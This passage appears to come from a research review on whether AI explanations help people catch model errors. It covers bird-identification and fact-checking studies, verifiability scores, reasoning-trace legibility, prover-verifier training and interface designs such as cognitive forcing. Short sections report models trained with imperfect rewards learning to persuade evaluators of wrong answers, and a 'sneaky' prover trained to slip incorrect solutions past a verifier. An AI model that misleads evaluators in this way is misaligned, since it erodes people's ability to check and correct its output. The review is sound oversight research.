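An explanation can also fail to match the AI's answer. Spitzer, Morrison and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Imperfections of XAI* with 136 people, many of whom knew a lot about birds. Participants named the bird in a photograph, saw the AI's suggestion with an explanation, and then gave a final answer. The explanation was either a written description or three photographs of similar birds. The AI was right on half of the 12 birds each person saw, and its explanations were wrong half the time, both when its answer was right and when it was wrong.

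An explanation counted as "wrong" if it did not fit the species the AI had suggested, either because the description contained a factual error, such as a grey head for a bird that doesn't have one, or because at least two of the photographs showed other species. An explanation could therefore be "correct" even when the AI had suggested the wrong species.

Photographs that matched the AI's wrong suggestion apparently misled the experts. When experts had first named the bird correctly and the AI then suggested a wrong species, they kept their answer only 29% of the time if three photographs matched the suggestion, compared with 57% if the photographs did not match.

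Mismatched photographs also did harm when the AI was right. Among non-experts whose first answer was wrong, the share who switched to the AI's correct suggestion was 26 percentage points lower with mismatched photographs than with matching ones. For errors in written descriptions, the gap was only 3 points. Anyone can see that three birds look different, but spotting a wrong colour in a sentence takes some knowledge or a careful look back at the picture.

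Some of the mismatched photographs showed the correct species. In one case, the AI called a Tennessee warbler an orange-crowned warbler, but all three photographs in its explanation showed Tennessee warblers. The explanation counted as wrong because it did not match the AI's answer. The mismatch may therefore have helped some participants by showing them the right bird as well as by making them suspicious.

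### Rationales with the evidence beside them

Showing a rationale does not necessarily increase over-reliance if people can easily look at the evidence. In the fact-checking study by Warren and colleagues, participants could open two short documents with one click. Rationales did not significantly increase acceptance of wrong verdicts, although the study was too small to rule out a moderate increase. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* reports that participants often used the evidence to identify persuasive but misleading explanations.

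In Si and colleagues' experiment, showing people the source passages alongside ChatGPT's explanation did not clearly help them catch its errors. When ChatGPT was wrong, people who saw both were 43% accurate, compared with 35% for those who saw only the explanation and 54% for those who saw only the passages. Because the groups were small, the improvement over the explanation alone could be due to chance. People who saw both did not ignore the passages, since they took about 2.7 minutes per claim, slightly longer than people who saw only the passages.

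The amount of reading may explain part of the difference between the two studies. Si and colleagues gave participants ten Wikipedia paragraphs per claim, averaging 188 words each, or nearly 1,900 words in total, while Warren and colleagues gave them two short extracts. Warren and colleagues' participants could also choose to do more research whenever the rationale and the evidence seemed to disagree, whereas Si and colleagues' participants had to call every claim true or false, even when the passages did not contain the answer.

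## Do more capable models give explanations that are easier to check?

More capable models may make mistakes that are harder for readers to spot. Zhu and colleagues tested this in *Justified or Just Convincing?*, using explanations that language models wrote for mathematics problems and factual questions. Stronger models gave more right answers, but their wrong answers were usually harder to recognise. Most of the readers were other language models, so this is only indirect evidence about people.

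### A score that gives errors equal weight

If a model is right 90% of the time, a reader who accepts every answer also judges 90% of them correctly. The balanced verifiability score avoids rewarding this. Raters judge each answer both without and with its explanation. The researchers sort the answers into four groups, according to whether the answer is right and whether the judgement without the explanation was correct. They then calculate how often the judgement with the explanation is correct in each group, and average the four results:

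$$v_{\text{bal}} = \tfrac{1}{4}\left(v_{\text{FP}} + v_{\text{TN}} + v_{\text{FN}} + v_{\text{TP}}\right)$$

FP and TN are the wrong answers that the rater accepted and rejected without the explanation. FN and TP are the right answers that the rater rejected and accepted. In this invented example, a model gets 80 of 100 answers right:

| Group | Answers | Correct judgements if the rater accepts everything | Correct judgements if the rater reads carefully |
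|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong, accepted without explanation (FP) | 12 | 0 (0%) | 6 (50%) |
| Wrong, rejected without explanation (TN) | 8 | 0 (0%) | 6 (75%) |
| Right, rejected without explanation (FN) | 10 | 10 (100%) | 8 (80%) |
| Right, accepted without explanation (TP) | 70 | 70 (100%) | 63 (90%) |
| **Total correct** | 100 | 80 | 83 |
| **Balanced score** | | **0.50** | **0.74** |

The careful reader makes only three more correct judgements but scores much higher. A rater who accepts everything or rejects everything scores 0.5, however accurate the model is. A rater who ignores the explanation and repeats their earlier judgement also scores 0.5, because they score 0 on two of the groups and 1 on the other two.

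### Nineteen students and three model raters

In the human study, 19 university students who had passed a screening test judged answers to 40 competition mathematics problems. Half of the answers were wrong. Each student saw eight answers with explanations and eight without, and had up to four minutes for each, with no paper or calculator.

The students were right 83.6% of the time without explanations and 80.9% with them. With 152 judgements in each condition, the difference is four judgements and could easily be due to chance. The students were already good at judging these answers unaided, so explanations had little room to improve their accuracy.

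For the rest of the paper, Zhu and colleagues used three small language models as raters, one each from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. The models were right 55.0% of the time when they judged a bare answer immediately and 85.0% of the time when they could reason first. When they had an explanation but no time to reason, they were right 84.8% of the time. The researchers therefore let the raters reason only when there was no explanation, since both setups came close to the students' accuracy.

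They also measured agreement between models and students with Cohen's kappa, which is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement. Kappa was 0.48 without explanations and 0.50 with them. Since half the answers were wrong, a kappa of 0.50 means agreement on roughly 75% of judgements. But two raters who are right 81% and 85% of the time would agree on about 72% even if their mistakes were unrelated. The model raters are about as accurate as the students, but there is little sign that the two groups misjudge the same answers.

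### How training changed the explanations

To see how training affects verifiability, the researchers followed two small open models, Tulu3.1-8B and OLMo2-7B, through four stages. The base model has only learned to predict text. Fine-tuning then trains it on example answers, and preference training teaches it to favour the kind of answer that judges preferred in earlier comparisons. The last stage is the released model. These are Tulu's results on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems:

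| Stage | Accuracy | Balanced score | FP | TN | FN | TP |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base | 32.4% | 0.737 | 0.703 | 0.897 | 0.633 | 0.716 |
| Fine-tuning | 65.9% | 0.854 | 0.717 | 0.872 | 0.872 | 0.955 |
| Preference training | 82.2% | 0.823 | 0.602 | 0.824 | 0.889 | 0.977 |
| Final release | 88.2% | 0.839 | 0.656 | 0.830 | 0.897 | 0.974 |

In Zhu and colleagues' tables, the final release always scored higher on verifiability than the base model, by 0.05 to 0.13 across the two models and four sets of questions. That is more improvement than they suggest when they conclude that accuracy rose greatly while verifiability changed little. Most of the gain came from raters becoming better at accepting right answers.

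The evidence on preference training is more worrying. In Tulu's FP group, the score fell from 0.717 to 0.602 after preference training, so raters caught fewer of the errors they had missed without an explanation. In all eight comparisons, the average score fell on wrong answers, by 0.02 to 0.08, and rose on right answers. The raters seem to have become more lenient, in the signal detection theory sense, accepting more answers of both kinds.

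The researchers suggest that preference training makes all explanations more fluent, which removes clues readers could use to spot errors. They did not measure fluency, so this remains a hypothesis. *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (2024) provides related evidence. Its models, trained with an imperfect reward, learned to persuade human evaluators even when the answer was wrong. Models rewarded directly for correct answers became more accurate, and this side effect was much smaller. But these models' explanations for reading questions were generally unconvincing, and evaluators often said they were unsure.

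### Stronger models and harder errors

Zhu and colleagues also compared seven models. The last two columns here average the two groups of wrong answers and the two groups of right ones, again for GSM8K:

| Model | Accuracy | Balanced score | Score on wrong answers | Score on right answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo2-7B | 75.4% | 0.760 | 0.60 | 0.92 |
| Llama3.1-8B | 77.9% | 0.804 | 0.68 | 0.93 |
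| Tulu3.1-8B | 88.2% | 0.788 | 0.64 | 0.94 |
| Grok-4 | 92.7% | 0.627 | 0.29 | 0.97 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 95.9% | 0.569 | 0.17 | 0.97 |
| Llama4-Maverick | 97.2% | 0.640 | 0.33 | 0.95 |
| Qwen3-8B | 97.8% | 0.653 | 0.26 | 0.95 |

The four most accurate models all score far lower on wrong answers. There are exceptions on other questions. On MATH500, a set of harder problems, Llama4-Maverick was 90.3% accurate and had the highest balanced score, 0.833. Model size can't fully explain the pattern either, because the Qwen3 model is about as small as the first three.

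A lower score also doesn't mean that raters miss more errors overall. At these rates, they would miss 5 to 9 errors in every 100 answers from Llama3.1-8B, but only 3 or 4 from DeepSeek-V3, because it makes so few errors. The ranges reflect uncertainty about how many wrong answers fall into each group.

Readers may catch a smaller share of a stronger model's errors even if its explanations are no worse. Suppose a weak model makes 20 obvious errors and 10 subtle ones, and readers catch 18 of the obvious errors and 2 of the subtle ones, or 67% overall. If a stronger model makes only the 10 subtle errors and explains them in the same way, readers catch 20%. Splitting the answers by whether raters judged them correctly without an explanation only roughly corrects for difficulty, because errors in the same group can still differ a lot in how hard they are to catch.

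Mistakes in the answer key could have a similar effect. If a model disagrees with the key on 2% of questions and the key is wrong on 1%, half of the model's apparent errors may be correct answers. A rater who correctly accepts those answers loses points.

Each set had only 200 questions, so a model with 98% accuracy gets very few wrong. The fractions in the tables imply that the models answered each question several times, but repeated errors on the same few questions add little evidence. The released Tulu model's score on GSM8K also varies between analyses, from 0.839 to 0.788 to 0.757, so a difference of a few hundredths means little unless it recurs across models.

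The human study did not compare stronger and weaker models, so it cannot show whether people find the stronger models' explanations harder to check. A fairer test would have people judge several models' explanations defending the same wrong answers.

### Following a long reasoning trace

Many models now produce a reasoning trace, a long text in which they work out an answer before giving it. In *Measuring Weak-to-Strong Legibility of Reasoning Models*, Roytburg, Sridhar and Ippolito (2026) compared traces from 12 open models. They used only problems that all the models had answered correctly, so differences in the difficulty of errors could not affect the result. They gave weaker models longer and longer parts of each trace and measured how often those models then reached the right answer.

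The most accurate model, GPT-OSS-120B, came 11th out of 12 for how much its traces helped weaker models. Kimi-K2-Thinking, one of the next most accurate, came first. Roytburg and colleagues report a correlation of −0.39 between accuracy and usefulness to weaker models, but the correlation based only on the 12 models' ranks is about −0.17. That is too weak to support a general rule that more accurate models write less helpful traces. Finishing a solution is also different from finding an error in it, although the usefulness measure had some success in predicting how well weak models could verify mathematical and logical reasoning.

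People tend to find raw reasoning traces tiring to read. In *Do Cognitively Interpretable Reasoning Traces Improve LLM Performance?* (Bhambri, Biswas and Kambhampati, 2025), 100 people rated traces or shorter explanations for questions about when events happened. On a five-point scale for understanding the reasoning, traces from the DeepSeek R1 model scored 3.46 and summaries of them scored 4.55. The traces scored 4.65 for mental demand, compared with 2.87 for the summaries. Yet training on the full traces worked best for three of the four smaller models tested. The ratings don't show whether people would find more errors in a summary, which may leave out the faulty step.

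A trace is also a poor guide to how the model reached its answer. In *Humans Perceive Wrong Narratives from AI Reasoning Texts*, Levy, Elyoseph and Goldberg (2025) deleted single sentences from traces and let the model continue, to find out which earlier sentences affected a later one. They then asked 80 people to pick the influential sentence from four options. People were right 29% of the time, compared with 25% for guessing.

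One trace was about a man who runs three 60-metre sprints three times a week. Removing "Hmm, let me break this down step by step" changed the later sentence saying that each sprint is 60 metres, while removing the sentence that gave the distance did not. Few readers would expect this, but they can still check the answer by calculating 3 × 3 × 60.

### Rewriting an explanation

Zhu and colleagues tried to make explanations easier to check by rewriting them without changing the answer. Three of their methods changed only the style: one used numbered steps, one used more formal and precise language, and one removed repetition. Two others added information.

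In the first method, reflect-and-rephrase, a model compares a solution with other solutions to the same problem, notes where they disagree, and rewrites the explanation to point out doubtful steps. In the second, oracle-rephrase, an explanation is split into separate claims, and a stronger model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, marks each one as correct, incorrect or impossible to verify. The rewritten explanation includes a visible note beside each doubtful claim.

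The table gives the lowest and highest change in the balanced score across three small models. MMLU and TruthfulQA are sets of factual questions.

| Rewrite | MATH500 | GSM8K | MMLU | TruthfulQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Numbered steps | −0.010 to +0.030 | −0.047 to −0.017 | +0.002 to +0.037 | −0.014 to +0.022 |
| Formal language | −0.003 to +0.028 | −0.040 to −0.015 | +0.009 to +0.029 | −0.011 to +0.009 |
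| Less repetition | −0.017 to +0.020 | −0.080 to −0.058 | 0 to +0.043 | −0.011 to +0.026 |
| Comparison with other solutions | +0.024 to +0.061 | +0.027 to +0.083 | 0 to +0.036 | −0.069 to +0.007 |
| Outside fact-checking | – | – | +0.045 to +0.086 | +0.026 to +0.069 |

Comparing solutions helped with mathematics, where a disagreement often points to a particular faulty step. It did not reliably help with factual questions, probably because a model that lacks a fact can repeat the same mistake in every answer. Fact-checking notes from a stronger outside model did help on factual questions, but that model had already done much of the verification, so a rater could improve just by following the notes. Someone with access to the stronger model could also ask it the original question.

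Adding uncertain language to the answers a model was least confident in hardly helped. The best results usually came from hedging every answer or none, and the gain was typically below 0.02. The models' confidence poorly predicted which answers were wrong.

### Layout and tone for human readers

Style may matter more to people than to model raters, which don't have to scroll or keep several numbers in mind. In *Improving Human Verification of LLM Reasoning through Interactive Explanation Interfaces*, Zhou, Nguyen and colleagues (2025) tested different layouts of the same reasoning with 125 students. Each student judged ten solutions to school mathematics problems and named the faulty step when they thought a solution was wrong.

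| Layout | Correct judgements | Faulty step identified | Seconds per solution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain text | 73.5% | 66.1% | 64.7 |
| Text in coloured, separate steps | 80.6% | 79.3% | 59.5 |
| Steps written like computer code | 82.5% | 80.1% | 60.1 |
| Diagram of linked steps | 85.6% | 85.2% | 57.9 |

All three interactive layouts also showed a summary of the problem beside the solution. The improvements in judging and locating errors were significant, but the differences in time between pairs of layouts were not.

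Nine of the ten solutions contained a planted error, so a student who marked every solution wrong would have scored 90%, more than the average for any layout. Some of the gain in correct judgements could therefore come from students being more suspicious. The figures for finding the faulty step are stronger evidence, because being suspicious doesn't by itself show a student where the mistake is.

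These solutions had only four to seven steps. For longer traces, *When the Chain Breaks* (2026) proposes a display called ReasonDiag, which marks steps along a line and highlights errors in the original text. Users can filter the steps by how many other steps depend on them or how much they contribute to the final answer.

The kind of error also affects whether people notice it. In *Critical or Compliant?* (Park, Deng and colleagues, 2025), 800 people each saw one AI moral judgement about a picture and a short text, with an explanation, and said whether the reasoning contained an error. They noticed planted contradictions 69.0% of the time and invented details 66.3% of the time, but missing steps only 39.4% of the time. They also reported an error in 15.5% of the explanations that had none.

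In a separate check of explanations from six models, missing steps were the most common error. They are harder to spot than contradictions, which are visible in the text, because the reader needs some idea of what should have been there. Some participants may also have thought the missing step too obvious to mention.

People reported an error in 50.4% of tentatively worded explanations, 47.0% of neutral ones and 40.5% of confident ones. These averages seem to include explanations without errors, so confident wording may have reduced false alarms as well as correct reports of errors. Still, the result suggests that hedging needs to be tested on people directly, whatever its effect on model raters.

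### Training a model to write for a weaker checker

Training can also reward a model for being easy to check. In *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of LLM outputs*, Kirchner, Chen and colleagues (2024) first trained a model only to get school mathematics problems right. Its solutions became longer and, late in training, largely unintelligible. People who had 45 seconds to judge each one became slower and less accurate.

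The researchers then trained a large model, the prover, to write for a much smaller one, the verifier:

1. The verifier learns to tell correct solutions from incorrect ones.
2. The prover learns two roles. In the helpful role it tries to write correct solutions that the verifier accepts, and in the sneaky role it tries to get incorrect solutions past the verifier.
3. The next verifier trains on solutions from both roles, and the process repeats.

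If $V'$ is the verifier's score for a solution minus the average score for that batch, the prover's reward is

$$R = \begin{cases} V' & \text{if } V' > 0 \text{ and the solution fits the role} \\ -V' & \text{if } V' > 0 \text{ and it does not fit} \\ -1 & \text{if } V' \le 0 \end{cases}$$

A convincing wrong solution therefore earns a reward in the sneaky role and a penalty in the helpful one.

Over several rounds, people became faster and more accurate at judging the helpful prover's solutions. By the end, these solutions were about as easy to judge as the original model's, and more of them were correct. The sneaky prover's solutions became harder to judge correctly, but Kirchner and colleagues warn that those data come from a pilot study with design flaws.

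A verifier with a thousandth of the prover's computing power worked well. Training became unstable when the verifier was ten times smaller than that, and a verifier as large as the prover led to accurate solutions that were hard to read.

Making solutions easier to check reduced accuracy to about 60%, compared with 80% for the model trained only to be correct. Kirchner and colleagues call this loss a legibility tax. In *Mitigating Legibility Tax with Decoupled Prover-Verifier Games*, Kim and Lee (2026) tried to avoid it by dividing the work between two models. One solves the problem, and the other, the translator, rewrites the solution so that a verifier can check it. The translator has to keep the solver's answer, but its training penalises convincing explanations of wrong answers.

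On 1,024 school problems, the solver was 57.0% accurate and the translated solutions were 56.9% accurate. A single model trained similarly to Kirchner and colleagues' prover reached 22.3%. That comparison may exaggerate the benefit, because the single model could not reason before writing its solution. The translated solutions also became shorter and more structured, but Kim and Lee did not test whether this made errors easier for people to find.

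## Can an interface make people check more carefully?

Rewriting an explanation can make an error easier to see, but only if the person checks the explanation. In the maze experiments, people accepted fewer wrong answers when correct answers paid more. Designers can rarely change how much a correct decision pays, but they can change the interface to make accepting the AI's answer slower, leave part of the work to the person, or show evidence in place of a recommendation.

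Several of these changes reduce over-reliance. To tell whether people are checking better or are just more suspicious, we also need to know how often they accept right answers. We can then calculate their sensitivity ($d'$).

### Slowing down acceptance

Hospitals use checklists and diagnostic "time-outs" to interrupt quick judgments, an approach psychologists call cognitive forcing. In *To Trust or to Think*, Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021) tested this approach with 199 online workers who received AI advice. Participants saw a photograph of a meal, picked the ingredient with the most carbohydrate from a list of about ten, and chose a replacement with less carbohydrate and a similar flavour. A simulated AI suggested replacements and showed how each scored on carbohydrate and similarity of flavour. It identified the ingredient with the most carbohydrate in 75% of the meals. In the rest, it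 missed that ingredient and suggested replacing one that contained little carbohydrate.

In the simple versions, people saw the suggestion and explanation at once. Three other versions added a hurdle:

- People gave their own answer first and could then revise it.
- People waited 30 seconds while a message said that the AI was processing the image.
- People saw the AI's suggestion only if they clicked a button.

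The three hurdles did not differ significantly from one another, so the table combines them. The last row is calculated from the others, given that the AI was wrong on a quarter of the meals.

| | No AI | Suggestion at once | Suggestion with a hurdle |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right ingredient, all meals | 42% | 56% | 57% |
| Right ingredient when the AI was wrong | 49% | 8% | 27% |
| Accepted the AI's wrong ingredient | – | 64% | 48% |
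| Right ingredient when the AI was right | 40% | 72% | 67% |

Over 100 meals, people with a hurdle would accept about 12 wrong suggestions instead of 16, but also only 50 right ones instead of 54, so overall accuracy hardly changed. They seem to have become somewhat better at telling right suggestions from wrong ones (sensitivity rose from about 0.22 to 0.49) and stricter about accepting them (the bias, $c$, rose from −0.47 to −0.20). The standard errors are large enough that the improvement in sensitivity could be chance. People may also have kept more of their own answers without studying the explanations more carefully. When the AI was wrong, people with a hurdle still did much worse than people who had no AI.

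The trade-off gets worse with a more accurate AI. If the AI were wrong on 10% of meals and people behaved the same way, their accuracy would be about 63% with a hurdle and 66% without. Hurdles also take time. A 30-second wait adds 50 minutes over 100 meals, and would lead to about one more right answer if the waiting version did as well as the average of the three.

Buçinca and colleagues conclude that people liked the most effective designs least, but their direct comparison supports this only weakly. People rated the versions with hurdles as more complex (2.95 out of 5, compared with 2.64), but the small drops in trust and in willingness to use the system could be due to chance. The conclusion rests mainly on correlations showing that people who gave lower ratings did better when the AI was wrong. That could happen with any design, because people who catch an AI making mistakes have good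 reason to trust it less.

The researchers also worried that forcing mainly helps people who enjoy effortful thinking, a trait called need for cognition. Over-reliance fell from 77% to 57% among people high in this trait, and from 50% to 37% among the others, though the second drop could be due to chance. But when the AI was wrong, the share who found the right ingredient rose by similar amounts, from 8% to 29% in the high group and from 9% to 26% in the other. The groups differ more clearly on a stricter measure, which counts an answer as right only if the person also chose the best replacement. When the AI was wrong, this share rose from 2% to 11% in the high group but only from 3% to 6% in the other, and the smaller rise could be due to chance. It was also the high group that trusted and liked the hurdles significantly less.

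Forcing people to think more carefully does not always work. *AI Watchdog* (2026) cites an experiment in which 373 participants assessed the risk of violence in psychiatric cases. Three forcing interventions failed to reduce the bias from AI recommendations, particularly among people with a low need for cognition, who tend not to enjoy effortful thinking. *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (2026) had people look for errors in AI-written plans and drafts with prompts called Assumptions, prompts called WhatIf, both or neither. People were most accurate with Assumptions, and those with WhatIf did slightly worse than those with no prompts, but most of the differences were too small to rule out chance.

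### Leaving part of the work to the person

A partial explanation gets people started and leaves them to work out the rest. *Cognitive Forcing for Better Decision-Making* reports two experiments that compared partial explanations with full explanations and with no explanation. In one, 264 people looked for the shortest path through a network, and in the other, 210 people corrected short texts.

In both experiments, people with partial explanations accepted fewer wrong suggestions than people with none, but more than people with full explanations. The improvement over no explanation fits Fok and Weld's prediction that most of a maze path would be enough to make checking worthwhile. The gap between partial and full explanations counts against the idea that people check better when an explanation takes more effort to use. If the full explanation is easy to follow, withholding half of it mostly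 seems to make checking harder.

People over-relied on the AI less, but they may also have turned down more correct suggestions. According to the study, how much an explanation helps depends on how difficult the task is. A half-finished explanation probably helps most when the remaining steps are short but the whole problem is too long to solve from scratch. People high in need for cognition gained more from the explanations and also performed better, as in the meal experiment.

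### A warning, highlights and a missing answer

An interface can also show advice without its conclusion. In *To Rely or Not to Rely?*, Bo, Wan and Anderson (2024) tested this and two other changes to advice from GPT-4o, a language model. Their 400 participants answered two difficult questions from the American law school admission test and estimated the number of chickpeas or jellybeans in two jars. Everyone answered alone before seeing the advice, and the researchers showed good and bad advice about equally often.

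A control group saw ordinary advice with an explanation. A second group saw the same advice with a disclaimer that began "Remember to verify this information". A third group saw red and pink highlights on words that the model had given a low probability. The last group saw an argument that never stated its answer or, for the jars, a calculation without its final step.

The table counts only cases where the advice differed from the person's first answer. For the jars, following advice means moving more than halfway towards it, and advice is bad if it would not have improved the person's estimate. The last column gives sensitivity, calculated from the published rates.

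| | Good advice followed | Bad advice resisted | $d'$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Law school questions** | | | |
| Ordinary advice | 66% | 44% | 0.26 |
| Disclaimer | 71% | 56% | 0.70 |
| Highlights | 52% | 62% | 0.36 |
| Answer left out | 58% | 63% | 0.53 |
| **Jars** | | | |
| Ordinary advice | 80% | 39% | 0.56 |
| Disclaimer | 74% | 47% | 0.57 |
| Highlights | 80% | 42% | 0.64 |
| Last step left out | 45% | 55% | 0.00 |

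On the law school questions, highlighting improbable words mostly made people less willing to follow advice, whether it was good or bad. Their ability to tell the two apart changed little. An improbable word is a weak sign of an error, since a model may just have several good words to choose from.

Leaving out the last step of the jar calculation did real damage. People followed good and bad advice equally often, and they took nearly twice as long over the advice, relative to their first answer, as the control group did. Many probably decided that finishing the sum was not worth the trouble. (The paper gives a p-value of 0.17 for the drop from 80% to 45%, which looks like a misprint for a gap that size in groups of about 100 people.)

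The disclaimer has the best result in the table and added the least time. Bo and colleagues measured appropriate reliance by dividing the share of good advice people followed by the share of bad advice they followed. The disclaimer raised this ratio from 1.17 to 1.62 on the law school questions (p = 0.04). But that was the only significant result among 12 comparisons of the ratio, and it came from two questions. The ratio can also rise when people become stricter but no better at telling good advice from bad. If the control group had kept its sensitivity and become as strict as the group with highlights, its ratio would have risen to about 1.26.

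Blanchard and colleagues describe another study of a general warning, in which a notice that ChatGPT can make mistakes did not change how medical students used its diagnostic advice. Descriptions of where a particular AI tends to fail improved error detection in three kinds of task. Unlike a general warning, which applies equally to every answer, a specific one shows people which answers are worth the effort of checking.

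None of the three changes significantly improved final accuracy. On the law school questions, people went from 36.0% correct alone to 46.1% with advice. They would have reached 62.1% if they had always picked the better of their own answer and the AI's. Across all versions of the law school task, people's confidence rose more after they wrongly followed or wrongly ignored the advice than after they chose well. Within individual groups, this difference was significant only in the highlights group. With the disclaimer, people who switched to the AI's answer gained less confidence when that answer was wrong.

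Everyone in this experiment had to answer before seeing the advice, which is one of Buçinca and colleagues' hurdles. Most experiments that measure switching also require this. People in them still follow a good deal of bad advice, so answering first is not enough to make them good at judging the AI's answers.

### Evidence without a recommendation

In *Explainable AI is Dead, Long Live Explainable AI!* (2023), the computer scientist Tim Miller proposed a larger change, which he calls evaluative AI. The system shows evidence for and against the options that a person is considering, and the person decides without a recommendation from the system.

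*Visual Evaluative AI* (2024) presents a tool of this kind for images of skin lesions, which shows what counts for and against each of several diagnoses. It uses a measure called weight of evidence. For a feature of the image and a possible diagnosis, this is

$$\text{weight} = \ln \frac{\Pr(\text{feature} \mid \text{diagnosis is right})}{\Pr(\text{feature} \mid \text{diagnosis is wrong})}$$

Suppose an irregular border appears in 60% of melanomas and 15% of other lesions. Its weight for melanoma is ln 4, or 1.39. A second feature that appears in 20% of melanomas and 40% of other lesions has a weight of ln 0.5, or −0.69. If the two features are independent within each group, their weights add up to 0.69, so seeing both features doubles the odds of melanoma. A doctor who started with odds of 1 to 10 would now put them at 1 to 5.

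One weakness is that a hurried user can treat the diagnosis with the largest total as a recommendation. In this example, the user would be ignoring how rare melanoma was to begin with.

Le, Miller and colleagues (2024), in *Towards the New XAI*, compared this approach with a conventional recommendation and with an explanation alone. People who saw evidence for and against were more accurate and relied on the AI less than either other group, though they under-relied on it slightly more than people who saw the recommendation. Their higher accuracy suggests that they didn't just reject the AI's view more often, because rejecting a mostly accurate AI at random would have made them less accurate. But if an AI makes many mistakes and people start out too trusting, they can also become more accurate by accepting its view less readily, without checking more carefully. When the screen shows no recommendation,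 "reliance" only means choosing what the AI would have chosen.

Weighing several options takes more effort than accepting one. *What Does Explainable AI Mean in Practice?* (2025) acknowledges that decision makers may prefer a simple recommendation, and suggests using evaluative AI when the consequences are serious and there is enough time to explore. Miller accepts that recommendations may still be best when there are many decisions to make. Another reason for caution is that when Si and colleagues showed people arguments for both sides, people lost part of the benefit in cases where the AI was right.

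### Questions before the answer

AI assistants increasingly ask a question or two before they answer, which helps them fit the answer to the user. Zheng, Zheng and colleagues (2026) found in *Is That Clear?* that people checked less when an assistant did this, although the questions might be expected to get them thinking.

The 180 participants each made three everyday decisions with an assistant, such as choosing a smart lock that someone could install within a week. The assistant first asked half of them about two preferences, such as whether they wanted to install the lock themselves. It then recommended a three-part plan for each decision. One of each person's three plans met every requirement, and the other two each broke one. A faulty plan might suit someone who wanted to install the lock themselves but include a lock that took two weeks to arrive. The requirements stayed on the screen,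 so people could find the error by comparing the plan with them.

| | No questions | Two questions first |
|---|---|---|
| Time reading the plan | 80.7 s | 55.0 s |
| Time evaluating it | 81.0 s | 60.4 s |
| Correct plans accepted unchanged | 61% | 76% |
| Faulty plans accepted unchanged | 39% | 52% |
| Sensitivity ($d'$) | 0.56 | 0.66 |
| Bias ($c$) | 0.00 | −0.38 |

The last two rows are calculated from the acceptance rates. People became much more inclined to accept plans, but their ability to tell good plans from faulty ones hardly changed. Rejecting a correct plan was not always a mistake, because people could ask for changes to suit their taste. Those requests fell from 19% to 11% of plans, so some of the extra acceptance is a real benefit of the questions. The time saved is also overstated, because the figures leave out the time people spent answering the questions.

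People missed the extra errors mostly in parts of the plan that the assistant had asked about. When the error was in one of those parts, they accepted 60% of plans and named the error in 23% of cases. When it was elsewhere, they accepted 43% and named the error in 37%. Zheng and colleagues think people may treat a topic as settled once they have discussed it. But the parts covered by questions also matched what the person had just asked for, while the remaining part followed a random preference, so the good fit could also explain the difference. People who had answered questions felt less need to double-check the plans, although they reported no more trust in the assistant.

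In a pilot test, the researchers also tried factual errors, which contradicted the plan's sources. Of 21 people, six noticed a broken requirement and only one noticed a factual error. People had to open a source to find the factual error, while the requirements were already in front of them.

### Tracing an answer to its evidence

Some tools are designed to make that search easier. *VArify* (Lee, Lam and colleagues, 2026) describes one for food scientists who ask a language model questions about foods, chemicals and diseases. The model draws on a database of relationships that software extracted from more than 155,000 papers. An error can enter when the software extracts a relationship from a paper, when the system searches the database, or when the model writes the answer. Someone who sees only the retrieved passages may be able to catch only the last kind of error.

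VArify first shows a summary of the evidence, with a diagram that links foods to chemicals and chemicals to diseases. Users see the answer after they tick a box to confirm they have reviewed the evidence. They can follow a link to the sentence in the original paper, correct a faulty search and run the question again.

Six food scientists tried the system in sessions of about an hour. One wondered why a question about heart disease had returned so few results, and found that the system had searched for "pulmonary heart disease", a narrower condition. The same scientist doubted a result saying that blueberries contain curcumin, and found that the source described an experiment in which researchers had injected curcumin into blueberries. Both discoveries depended on the scientist knowing enough to find the results odd.

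Participants had mixed reactions to the hurdle. One studied the diagram before revealing the answer, another found the delay confusing, and two sometimes overlooked the box. A language model also writes the summary, so people who rely on the summary could miss whatever it leaves out.

Lee and colleagues did not measure time or count missed errors, and they do not claim that the tool reduces over-reliance. It is therefore unknown whether the tool helps users tell right answers from wrong ones, or whether the extra inspection is worth the time. The tool also does not alert users to relevant evidence that the search missed and they don't know about.

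## What does checking AI output cost people at work?

An extra minute spent checking each answer matters little in an experiment with ten answers, but it adds up quickly at work. MIT Solve, which runs competitions for projects with a social purpose, received more than 2,900 applications in 2025. Its *Generative AI for Philanthropic Workflows* estimates that screening them by hand would have taken over 190 hours, or about four minutes per application, and reports that an AI tool halved the time.

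### Screening 48 innovations

MIT Solve also took part in an experiment on submissions to its 2024 Global Health Equity Challenge. In *Narrative AI and the Human-AI Oversight Paradox in Evaluating Early-Stage Innovations* (Lane, Boussioux and colleagues, 2025), 228 people made 3,002 decisions on whether to advance 48 submissions to the next round. They worked without AI, with a language model's recommendation to pass or reject, or with the recommendation and a written rationale.

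The 228 people included both experts and non-experts, according to *AI in the Driver's Seat?*, a Foster School of Business interview with Léonard Boussioux, one of the researchers. Wright (2026), in *AI explanations may do more harm than good*, calls them experienced evaluators.

*AI explanations can weaken independent judgment*, a summary of the research by the technology firm Okoone, reports that people who never saw the AI's recommendations made the same decision as the AI 54% of the time. People who saw them agreed about 75% of the time, with or without a rationale. Out of 100 decisions, people would have differed from the AI on 46 without its recommendations, and seeing them reduced that number by about 21.

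Rationales mattered most when the AI recommended rejection. Wright reports that they led people to reject substantially more submissions that a panel of experts thought should advance (false negatives), but gives no rates. Okoone adds that the panel had four members and that people let through fewer weak submissions (false positives).

The type of mistake people make can matter even when the total number stays the same. Suppose that people with bare recommendations let through 15 weak submissions and reject 8 good ones, while people with rationales let through 10 and reject 13. Both groups make 23 mistakes. If passing a weak submission to the next round does one unit of harm and rejecting a good one does three, the total harm is 39 units with bare recommendations and 49 with rationales. In a fraud check, where letting a bad case through may be the worse mistake, the same shift could be an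 improvement.

Accounts of the experiment differ on whether AI help improved decisions. According to the 2025 abstract by Lane and colleagues, people did better with either kind of AI help than with none. In the later version that Wright describes, only recommendations without rationales improved decisions. In both versions, rationales made people follow the AI more but did not improve decisions more than the recommendation alone did. The quality of a decision is also less certain here than in a maze, because a panel of experts can be wrong about which early-stage projects deserve a chance. Even so, the result fits the laboratory findings on persuasive explanations fairly well.

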